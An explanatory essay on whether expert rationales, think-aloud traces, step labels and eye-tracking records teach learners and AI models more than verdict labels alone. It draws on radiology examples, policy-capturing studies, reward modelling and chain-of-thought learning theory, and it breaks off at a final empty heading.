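# Can rater rationales and process traces transmit expert judgement better than verdict labels?

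## What can be recorded when an expert judges a case

Expert judgement is a practised person's ability to reach a sound conclusion about a particular case, such as an X-ray, a loan application or a draft contract. People who train AI models want to pass that ability on, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Like a junior doctor, the model learns from some record that the expert leaves behind. The most common record is the expert's conclusion alone. She can also write down her reasons, think aloud while she works, mark someone else's attempt step by step, or have an instrument track her eye movements. These records differ in cost and in how much of her judgement they capture, and it is not obvious which helps a learner most.

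### One verdict from two radiologists

Suppose two radiologists, A and B, read the same chest X-ray and each writes "refer", meaning that the patient should have further tests. A has noticed a nodule, a small rounded spot that may be an early cancer, half hidden behind the heart. B has missed the nodule and is alarmed by a harmless shadow where a rib crosses a blood vessel. On the next X-ray, the space behind the heart is clear but a similar rib shadow appears, so A writes "normal" and B writes "refer" again.

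Mistakes like B's are common. A chest X-ray flattens ribs, vessels and heart into one image, and *Oblique views of chest radiography from a designed rotation angle recommendation* cites studies in which readers missed roughly 18 to 32% of nodules, partly because other structures lay over them. In the films used in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, radiologists missed 8 of 65 nodules or masses. Readers also commonly disagree with each other. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had five specialist chest radiologists read the same 59 films in one round and the same 50 in another. Their agreement on which abnormalities were present was fairly low, though in line with similar studies.

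### Five records of the same judgement

On the film with the nodule, A could leave any of the following.

| Record | Who makes it, and when | Whose work it concerns | What it might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict label | The expert, once she has decided | Her own | "Refer" |
| Rationale | The expert, usually after deciding | Her own | "Rounded spot behind the heart", or an outline drawn round it |
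| Think-aloud trace | The expert, while deciding | Her own | "Heart border… something behind it… vessel? No, too round" |
| Step label | The expert, after the learner has worked | The learner's | "Wrong", against a trainee's line "nothing behind the heart" |
| Perception record | Usually an instrument, while she looks | Her own | Three returns of her gaze to the same spot |

A *verdict label* is only the expert's conclusion on a case, given as a class, a score or a choice. It omits her reasons and usually how close the call was. The single label "refer" on the first film cannot distinguish A from B, but a long enough run of labels would begin to, because their verdicts differ on films like the second one.

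A *rationale* is a reason for a verdict, given either as written text or as highlighted parts of the case. In the example, a rationale would expose B's mistake at once, since B would point to the rib. But the expert prepares a rationale for a reader, and she leaves out what seemed too obvious to mention and much of what she considered and dropped. It may also be a justification she came up with after reaching the verdict. People sometimes sincerely give a reason that did not produce their judgement, which psychologists call confabulation.

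A *think-aloud trace* avoids part of that problem because it is a kind of *process trace*, a record made while the judgement is still forming. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people who think aloud voice the information they are attending to in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, ask participants to focus on the task and just voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. As a warm-up they suggest a mental calculation such as 24 × 36, which produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "let's see". In some 30 studies they had reviewed, thinking aloud in this way did not alter the sequence of thoughts. Asking people to explain themselves often changed their performance, mostly for the better, because people who are explaining tend to adopt a more orderly strategy that is easier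 to communicate.

By that standard, a radiologist's dictated report is a hybrid. She dictates it while looking at the film but addresses it to a colleague, so it is closer to an explanation than its timing suggests. Timing still makes some difference. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), reports that people gave during a decision revealed more of its intermediate steps than reports they gave afterwards.

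Think-aloud studies used to be small because people had to transcribe and code every recording. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the speech and mapped the routes each player had tried, and its coding agreed moderately with that of human coders. However, arithmetic is easy to put into words, and it is less clear that a judgement made from a glance at an X-ray is too.

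Even a perfectly honest trace often records only part of the knowledge and processes behind a successful performance, as Ericsson and Simon themselves say. Part of what is missing is *tacit knowledge*, which is what an expert can do but cannot fully put into words. Delaney (1998), in *Knowledge, tacit*, traces the term to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who doubted that explicit statements could fully capture what scientists know. In Polanyi's words, "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, uses recognising a face as an everyday example. If A recognises nodules the way most people recognise faces, "too round" may poorly describe what she noticed, and this limits her written reasons as much as her spoken ones.

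A *step label* is an expert's mark of right or wrong on one step of the learner's own work. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), human labellers marked each step of mathematical solutions that a model had written. For *ToolComp* (2025), annotators also rewrote each wrong step and the model carried on from the corrected version, so that record includes some of the annotators' own work. Step labels leave out anything the learner never attempted. If a trainee writes "heart size normal, no fracture, therefore normal", A can approve the first two steps and reject the last, but none of these marks shows the trainee that they should have looked behind the heart. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, makes the general point that such a mark records whether the step is correct, which need not mean that the learner is on the right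 path.

A *perception record* aims to capture what the expert notices, how she groups it and what stands out to her before she argues for a conclusion. This noticing is itself a skill. Eye tracking is a common way to record it, and a perception record made this way is also a process trace. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues sampled radiologists' gaze a thousand times a second while they dictated, then had them outline each abnormality on the film. The match between gaze and outline peaked about 2.5 seconds before the radiologist finished naming the finding. A map of where a radiologist had looked on a given film correlated with the outlines at 0.38, but an average map over all films reached 0.33, so much of the match came from where radiologists usually look on any film.

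Gaze recordings also omit what the expert concluded about what she looked at. A and B may both look at the rib shadow, A just long enough to dismiss it. With a single reader, it is also hard to tell skill from habit. *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking* (2020) pairs eye movements with dictation, but all of its recordings come from one radiologist.

### How a model learns from a record

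A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable values. In *supervised learning*, developers train it on cases paired with the answers they want. The model takes the first film and returns a probability *p* for "refer". If the expert's label is "refer", the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* = 0.1. The program then adjusts each value slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next film.

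The model can lower its penalty by using any pattern that goes along with "refer" in the training films, and nothing in this procedure directs it to the nodule. If the labels come from both A and B, it could use the rib shadow instead.

These labels suit questions with a short list of possible answers. When the output is a whole radiology report, no single text is the right one, and it is easier to say which of two reports is better than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect *preference pairs*, which consist of two outputs for the same prompt and a rater's record of which is better. Lambert stresses that the chosen output need not be correct. A rater may choose the clearer of two draft reports even though both miss the nodule.

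From many such pairs developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered so that it returns a single score *r* for any output. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

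If two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses either one is 0.5, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scored output's probability to 0.88. Training raises the score of the chosen output relative to the rejected one until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the comparisons don't fully determine the scores for outputs unlike those the raters saw.

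The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle can repeat many times with no human reading the answers. If the raters preferred long reports, the reward model will probably have learned to give long reports higher scores, and the language model will learn to write at length.

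In *outcome supervision*, a rater or a checking program judges only the end result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalises this as a setting where the learner's whole path is visible, but the outcome of the final answer is the only evidence about any one step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preference pairs over whole answers as an extension of this idea. *Process supervision* adds step labels, which let a reward model score each step separately. Step labels cost more because an expert or a formal checker has to go through every step. For mathematics with known answers, a program can supply the outcome labels for free, as it did in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where people still had to label the steps.

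Developers have no standard way to use rationales, think-aloud traces and gaze in training. They can train a model to imitate the expert's text, or add an extra penalty when the model relies on parts of the case that the expert did not highlight.

### Raters and experts

A *rater* is anyone who judges outputs for a training or test set. Many raters are crowd workers with no special knowledge of the subject, and their labels sometimes differ from those of experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from language models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Jha treats that figure as a lower bound because items that produce such agreement tend to be easier. The experts were not a consistent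 standard either, since the two disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons.

Crowd workers and experts can also read the same words differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers found strong signs that a reply showed understanding of the other person's feelings in 50% of one set of conversations, while experts found them in 20%. The study suggests that the crowd lacked nuance or gave too little weight to context.

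*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues against averaging away such differences among experts, because their disagreement is part of what a study of their judgement should explain. Averaging A's judgements with B's would also give worse results than using A's alone. The differences matter for research on richer records too, since much of it relies on crowd workers, whose highlights might help a model where an expert's would not, or the reverse.

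### Four tests of a better record

One way to compare two records is by *accuracy per case*. A researcher could give one model 1,000 films with verdicts and another the same films with verdicts and reasons, then count each model's errors on new films. This comparison favours the richer record because it does not account for the extra work of recording reasons.

Measuring *accuracy per hour of expert time* removes that advantage. A *matched-budget comparison* sets the richer record against the plain labels that the same money or time would have produced. *ER-Test* (2022) timed crowd workers on short film reviews. They took 141 seconds to label a review as positive or negative, 110 seconds to highlight the words that supported a label already given, and 263 seconds to do both. Forty-eight hours of work would produce 1,229 new reviews with labels, or 657 with labels and highlights, so each highlighted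 review has to be worth nearly two plain ones to justify the extra time. The ratio may be worse for experts. Medical professionals who highlighted evidence for *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, spent 31 minutes on each document, at an average cost of $13. If a radiologist reaches a verdict in seconds but needs minutes to justify it, each justification would have to be worth many extra verdicts.

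*Accuracy on unfamiliar cases* is how well the learner judges cases unlike those in training, such as X-ray films from another hospital. One of the better methods in *ER-Test* penalised a model for relying on words that people had not highlighted. This made almost no difference on reviews like those in training, where accuracy was 94.1%, against 94.2% for labels alone. On longer film reviews from another source, it raised accuracy from 89.8% to 95.5%. The size of that gain is uncertain because the labels-only model's accuracy varied widely between training runs. Some other ways of using the same highlights did worse than labels alone.

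Whether highlighting or new labels helped more also depended on the annotation time available. Half an hour of highlighting reviews that already had labels helped about as much, on average, as 24 hours of labelling new ones, but with large time budgets new labels helped more. The new labels were at a disadvantage, though, because they came from different people than the original labels, and small batches of them tended to lower accuracy at first.

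The remaining test is *agreement with the expert about what matters in a case*. A model that has learned to rely on B's rib shadow can score well on every measure of accuracy as long as rib shadows and real nodules appear in the same films. To catch it, a tester could erase the nodule from a film and see whether the model still outputs "refer", or compare the regions the model relies on with the ones A outlined. A draws her outlines after she has decided, so a model that matches them perfectly agrees with her account of what mattered, which may differ from what she first noticed.

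## How much can be recovered from verdicts alone

Verdict labels are the cheapest of these records to collect, and a long run of them can show what radiologists A and B each respond to. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces this idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who wanted to work out "what is on the corn judge's mind" from the scores judges gave ears of corn.

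### Fitting a policy to verdicts

In the method psychologists call *policy capturing*, an expert judges many cases, someone describes every case by the same list of features (or "cues"), and a regression finds the feature weights that best reproduce her verdicts.

Suppose A scores 200 films from 0 to 10 for how suspicious they look. An assistant codes each film for the diameter of the most prominent spot in millimetres, whether its edge is ragged (1 or 0) and whether a rib crosses it (1 or 0). The regression might return:

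$$\text{score} = 1 + 0.3 \times \text{diameter} + 2 \times \text{ragged edge} - 1.5 \times \text{rib crossing}$$

A ragged 10 mm spot clear of the ribs then scores 6. The same regression on B's scores would give the rib crossing a positive weight, which exposes B's mistake without anyone asking B for a reason. Plain labels are attractive mainly because a verdict comes from whatever the expert really did, while a stated reason may be confabulated.

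The equation need not describe her thinking. Dawes calls such models "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judge's verdicts, although the judge may never compute a weighted sum, even unconsciously.

### Models that outpredict their judge

A model fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' judgements of 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with those diagnoses.

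The average psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average model's correlation was 0.31. The gain is small but consistent, since 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were modelled on. Even when Goldberg built the models from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, 72% still predicted better.

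The *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik helps to explain this result. It places the features of a case in the middle, like a lens, with the truth on one side and the judgement on the other. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the features to the truth and another to the judge's verdicts, and the following equation connects the two:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

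- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and truth.
- $R_e$ is how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the truth.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum can predict the judge's verdicts.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high when the judge weights the features as the truth requires.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

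Goldberg's average psychologist had $G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77 and $C$ = 0.08. The first term is 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, and their sum matches the psychologist's accuracy to within rounding. A model of the judge applies the same weights every time, so its $R_s$ is 1, the second term is zero, and its accuracy is $G R_e$, or 0.31. The model therefore gains 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses the 0.05 that the psychologist got from something outside the weighted sum.

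Consistency helps because people get tired, bored and distracted, so they give different verdicts on identical cases. These fluctuations are unrelated to the patient's condition and can only lower the verdicts' correlation with the truth. A regression fitted to many verdicts averages out the fluctuations.

Averaging several experts has a similar effect. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical model of an individual psychologist, and modelling that mean did not improve it further. A developer with money for richer records could therefore spend it on second opinions instead, although Goldberg points out that having every judge rate every case is inefficient.

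Later reviews broadly confirm the advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, since few real judges get either. Across the remaining 52 tasks, the models' average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts. Correcting a smaller set of studies for measurement error raised the overall advantage to 0.23 and changed the pattern across experts and novices, so Kaufmann and Wittmann see no clear evidence that expertise affects the size of the advantage.

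Even a tie would be a strong result for passing on expert judgement. It would mean that a weighted sum fitted to a few hundred labels can stand in for the expert on new cases of the same kind, at least when someone has already reduced those cases to numbers.

### Weights that the verdicts leave open

The regression may not have recovered the expert's policy. Dawes tested whether it had by comparing models of judges with models that kept the direction of each feature's weight but set its size at random. Better exam results, for example, always counted in a student's favour, but by a random amount. Dawes and a colleague made 10,000 such models for each task.

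| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

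*Average correlation with the right answer, from Dawes.*

The random weights did about as well as the captured ones, and equal weights did better than both. On these tasks, then, the size of the judges' weights carried little useful knowledge. Performance depended on the choice of features and the sign of each weight. The researchers supplied the features to every model and set the signs for the random and equal weights, so those two kinds of model used nothing from the judges' verdicts.

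Random weights work because very different weights often produce similar verdicts. Suppose two features, X and Y, are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale. A judge who uses X + 2Y and one who uses 2X + Y disagree about which feature matters more, yet their scores correlate at 0.80. If X and Y themselves correlate at 0.6, the two judges' scores correlate at 0.95. Since judges are also inconsistent, their verdicts may be practically impossible to tell apart. The regression will still give precise-looking weights, but other weights would fit nearly as well.

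This is a serious problem in practice because features of real cases usually overlap. All the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth classified had some overlap between features, while 62% of the laboratory studies had none. People may also rely on whichever of the overlapping features is easier to see in each case, and a single set of weights cannot represent that switching. One remedy is to choose cases that have one feature without the other. The film with a rib shadow and no nodule was enough to separate A from B, whereas a hundred films showing both might not have been.

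Another remedy is to ask experts for their weights. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, fitted weights reproduced people's judgements more accurately than the weights those people stated. The two sets of weights made very similar predictions when the stated policy was essentially a plain sum, but much less similar predictions when people said that the importance of one feature depended on another. But similar predictions are weak evidence that people know their own weights, since X + 2Y and 2X + Y also make similar predictions.

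### Features that nobody coded

A regression cannot give weight to a feature that is missing from its list. If the assistant never codes the space behind the heart, A's most valuable habit, checking that space, will show up only as unexplained variation in A's scores. The fitted model will leave it out, along with the effects of A's lapses of attention.

The term $C$ in the lens equation gives some idea of how much is lost. It rises above zero when the judge and the truth both depend on something outside the weighted sum, such as an uncoded feature or a combination of features. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, $C$ averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges found the features themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03), which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had not included. Both differences may partly reflect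 how the figures were compiled, because many laboratory papers reported no value for $C$ and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero.

Coding a feature badly can also hide what an expert knows. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models only 72%, an apparent exception to the usual result that models outperform the experts they are fitted to. But some ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

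Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. That predictive information could not have been recovered from the ratings alone. The study was small, though, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list only three pathologists as its judges.

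A neural network doesn't need features coded by hand, because it can form its own from the pixels of a film. It could in principle learn to use the space behind the heart from A's labels alone. But it needs far more labels than a regression with three features, and its internal features are much harder to interpret than three weights. It can also still confuse features that always appear together, such as nodules and rib shadows.

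### What novices learn from answers

People are worse than regressions at inferring a policy from a series of answers. Researchers have studied this with tasks in which a learner predicts a quantity from several features over many trials. Under *outcome feedback*, the learner sees the right answer after each trial, much like a trainee who sees only A's verdicts.

The main alternative is *cognitive feedback*. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) divides it into three parts, following a 1989 review by Balzer and two colleagues. Task information tells learners how each feature relates to the right answer, cognitive information describes how they have been using the features, and functional validity information describes how well their judgements match the right answers. For example, a learner might hear that ragged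 edges matter twice as much as size, that he has been treating them as equal, and that his scores correlate with the truth at 0.5. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) reports that the 1992 experiment showed task information was the necessary part.

Karelaia and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion from 163 learning tasks, which gave people about 100 practice cases on average. Accuracy rose by 0.18 over the practice. After allowing for people's starting level and the type of task, there was no evidence that outcome feedback or showing people their own weights helped. Task information did help, and people who received it improved by 0.35 on a combined measure of good weighting and consistency ($G R_s$), compared with 0.28 for people who received no feedback.

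How far outcome feedback falls short may depend on what learners already know. Adelman (1981) found that cognitive feedback led to higher achievement than outcome feedback when the content of the task gave no hint of how the features related to the answer, even if the features predicted it perfectly. A medical student already knows that ragged edges are a bad sign, so outcome feedback may teach that student more than it teaches someone working with abstract symbols.

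Labels can still be useful for teaching people. A developer could fit a regression to A's verdicts and show trainees the resulting weights, which would condense a thousand answers into something close to task information. The trainees would learn A's policy rather than the truth, but that is the aim when nobody has a better standard than A.

### Steps that a language model drew from tutors' replies

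Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried a version of this with a language model instead of the regression and written advice instead of weights. They used online chats between maths tutors and children in the first five school grades. Each chat ends with a child's mistake and is paired with the reply a novice tutor sent and the reply an expert would have given. In one, a child calls a five-sided shape an octagon. The expert praises the attempt, explains that an octagon has eight sides, like an octopus has eight tentacles, and adds that the prefix for five is "pent".

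Cho and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 chats as a series of decisions. The version they later showed to novices had eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They compared these with three steps that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors: infer the type of error, determine a strategy and identify the intention behind it, each with a menu of options.

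The comparison included two more sets of steps, both written by GPT-4o. It wrote the first without seeing any chats. For the second, it saw the chats but could use only three steps, the same number as in the experts' version.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored its own replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read three worked examples, along with one set of steps or none, and then each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers measured how far the replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

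| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices in group | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no chats seen | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from chats, limited to three | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from chats, no limit | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

*Average scores in points on the 10-point scale, from Cho and colleagues.*

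The unlimited steps from the chats scored 0.25 points higher than the experts' own steps in the first study and 0.52 points higher in the second. Both differences are statistically significant. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. They interpret the result as GPT-4o finding knowledge in the experts' replies that the experts could not put into words.

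The detailed scores support a more modest conclusion, because most of the advantage was in caring, where the steps from the chats scored 0.45 points higher in the first study and 0.82 higher in the second. Differences in usefulness, which covers whether a reply helps the child understand the mistake, were not significant in either study. GPT-4o's second step was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The experts' framework mentions encouragement only as one of many options. Tutors need little tacit knowledge to know that they should be kind to a child, so the experts' version may have scored lower because of its format.

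The three-step condition supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4o had to be as brief as the experts' framework, its steps were not significantly better than theirs in either study. Generic advice on correcting students, taken from two American colleges' teaching pages, also matched the steps from the chats on overall score when GPT-4o wrote the replies. But the steps from the chats scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher than that advice on usefulness, which is the paper's best evidence that they contain something specific to teaching maths.

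It is also unclear how much the chats contributed. They helped with GPT-4o, whose replies were low and unstable in quality when the steps came from only one to three chats. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steps written without any chats did not differ significantly from steps based on them. The experts' replies may have added little to what those models had already learned. But the steps that Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, produced from the chats did worse than the experts' own steps.

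The scores also need caution, because GPT-4o extracted the steps, wrote the replies in the first study and marked all the results. The main findings held when another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, did the marking. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies, and their overall ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71. Agreement was stronger on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54), so the scores are less dependable for usefulness, which matters more for teaching. GPT-4o rated the experts' real replies only about 0.04 points higher than those it wrote with no guidance, so its marking is a doubtful test of whether someone has acquired the experts' skill. The studies also did not test whether any child learned more.

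Even a cleaner result would have provided little evidence about verdict labels, because a tutor's reply contains far more than a verdict. A label for the octagon chat might be "confused two prefixes" or "give a hint". The reply also shows the expert's tone, the order of the points and the octopus example, and GPT-4o could compare each of these with a novice's reply to the same mistake. The experiment shows that a model can turn examples of expert work into advice that novices can use, but not whether it could do so from labels alone.

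### Readable criteria from preference pairs

Preference pairs fall between labels and full replies, since the rater records only a choice but both outputs can be read. Policy capturing extends easily to them. If each score in the Bradley–Terry model is a weighted sum of features, the difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the differences in features, and ordinary logistic regression can estimate the weights. If the weight for "admits uncertainty" were 1.1, the rater would choose an answer that admits uncertainty over an otherwise equal one that doesn't about 75% of the time.

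A language model can supply the list of features. The developer shows it some pairs, asks what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and turns its answers into candidate criteria. The model then marks every pair on each criterion, and the developer keeps the criteria that predict the rater's choices on pairs held back for testing. The result is a short written policy that the rater can read and correct, unlike a reward model's single score.

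The weaknesses of policy capturing also carry over. If well-argued answers tend to be longer, a preference for length may fit the choices as well as a preference for good arguments. The list can contain only criteria that the language model generates and can apply. If a radiologist rejects a draft report because it misses a nodule, a model that cannot detect the nodule will have to attribute the rejection to something else, perhaps the report's style.

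## What a reasoning trace adds to a label, and whether the learner uses its content

A verdict label can rule out a policy only on a case where that policy gives a different verdict. If two policies agree on 99 films in every 100, a learner needs about 100 labels on average to reach a film on which they differ. A trace can distinguish the policies even when their verdicts match, as they did when radiologists A and B both wrote "refer".

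*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) calculates how many fewer cases a learner could need if it trains on reasoning traces as well as labels. The reduction could be very large, but it depends on an assumption that an expert's notes may not meet. Experiments with deliberately mismatched traces raise another doubt, because a model can benefit from traces without using their content.

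### A rule that returns a verdict and a trace

In the usual theory of learning from labels, a learner starts with a list of candidate rules, receives cases with the expert's verdicts, and keeps a rule that fits all of them. Altabaa and colleagues have each rule return both a verdict and a trace, written $h(x) = (y, z)$, where $x$ is the case, $y$ the verdict and $z$ the trace. For a radiologist, $z$ could be the sequence of places she checked. The true rule, $h_\star$, represents the expert.

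A candidate rule can now be wrong in two ways:

- Its *verdict error* is the share of cases on which its verdict differs from the expert's.
- Its *trace error* is the share of cases on which its verdict, its trace or both differ from hers.

The learner is trained to reduce the trace error but tested only on the verdict error. The verdict error can never exceed the trace error, so earlier theory aimed for a low trace error. For a finite list of rules, this approach has no guaranteed saving over labels, because getting the trace error below 1% requires as many traced cases as the number of labelled cases needed to get the verdict error below 1%.

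Altabaa and colleagues get a better result by asking how easily a trace exposes the rules that matter, which are those with too many wrong verdicts. They call their measure *chain-of-thought information*:

$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h \text{ with verdict error} > \varepsilon} \; -\ln \Pr\left[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same trace and the same verdict}\right]$$

The probability in the formula is the chance that a random case fails to expose the rule $h$. The information is 0 if no case exposes the rule, 0.69 if half of all cases do, and infinite if every case does. The minimum is the value for the bad rule that is hardest to expose.

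With $N$ candidate rules and a tolerated failure probability of $\delta$, the number of traced cases that suffices is

$$m = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

If $d$ is the size of the learning problem, the learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ cases with labels alone and about $d/I(\varepsilon)$ with traces. Since $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, traces cannot raise the number of cases needed as long as the true rule is on the learner's list.

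### Fifteen traced cases or a thousand labels

Suppose the learner has 1,024 candidate rules and must have at least a 95% chance of ending up with one that gives the wrong verdict on at most 1% of cases. Suppose also that every wrong rule differs from the expert's, in trace or verdict, on at least half of all cases.

| | With traces | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one bad rule fits one case | At most 0.5 | At most 0.99 |
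| Chance that it fits *n* cases in a row | At most 0.5ⁿ | At most 0.99ⁿ |
| Chance that any of the 1,024 rules does so | At most 1,024 × 0.5ⁿ | At most 1,024 × 0.99ⁿ |
| Smallest *n* that brings this below 0.05 | 15 | 988 |

After 14 traced cases, the chance that some bad rule still fits everything is at most 1,024/16,384, or 6.3%. One more case halves this to 3.1%, which is within the 5% limit. The formula gives the same answer: its numerator is ln 1,024 + ln 20, or 9.93, and dividing by 0.693 gives 14.3, which rounds up to 15 cases. For labels, the denominator is −ln 0.99, or 0.01005, and the result is 988 cases.

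Each traced case replaces about 66 labels here. Given equal rater time, traces would therefore do better than labels unless each took more than about 66 times as long to record as a verdict alone. If a radiologist needs ten seconds for a verdict, a trace could take almost eleven minutes and still be the better use of time.

Most of this advantage comes from the assumption that half of all cases expose a wrong rule. If only 5% did, the learner would need 194 traced cases, and at 1% it would need 988 again. So what the expert records matters a great deal. Altabaa and colleagues compare traces to codewords, which are easiest to tell apart when they differ most. Asking A and B which spot worried them most would separate them quickly, but asking whether they checked the whole film would probably get the same "yes" from both.

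They also prove lower bounds, which show that the saving is not just an artefact of a generous calculation. Suppose a rule with too many wrong verdicts differs from the expert's rule on exactly half of cases. After four traced cases, the learner still has at least a 5% chance of being unable to tell the two rules apart. With labels alone and a bad rule whose verdict error is barely over 1%, that chance is still at least 5% after 298 cases. A further bound grows with the number of clearly different rules and allows for mistakes in recording the traces.

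Simulations agreed well with the calculations. In one, each rule was a simple machine that read a string of ten symbols, moving from state to state, and the verdict was whether it finished in a particular state. The trace listed every state it visited. Altabaa and colleagues predicted that one string with its trace would teach the learner as much as about 600 strings with only a verdict, and they observed a gain of 100 to 1,000 times. Showing only the first part of each trace gave most of the benefit. In another simulation, each rule repeatedly added a binary digit to a sequence, based on a weighting of the previous eight. The predicted gain was about 6 times, and the observed gain about 5. Because the predicted gain differed a hundredfold between two well-defined mathematical tasks, neither figure can tell us how much a radiologist's notes would help a learner.

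Later theory suggests that traces matter more when the reasoning is long. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies an expert who repeatedly applies one rule, adding a symbol to what she has written each time, until the last symbol gives her verdict. For a broad range of rules, the number of cases a learner needs does not depend on the number of steps if each case includes the expert's trace. If the learner sees only verdicts, the number of cases needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

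Human reasoning also varies from one occasion to the next. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) let the expert choose each step partly at random, so a trace is only one sample of what she might have written. In one standard family of rules, which look back over the last $d$ symbols, a learner still needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ traces, compared with $d^2/\varepsilon$ final answers when the reasoning is $d^2$ steps long. An efficient program can learn these rules from traces but, under a common assumption from cryptography, not from final answers alone.

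### One process behind both records

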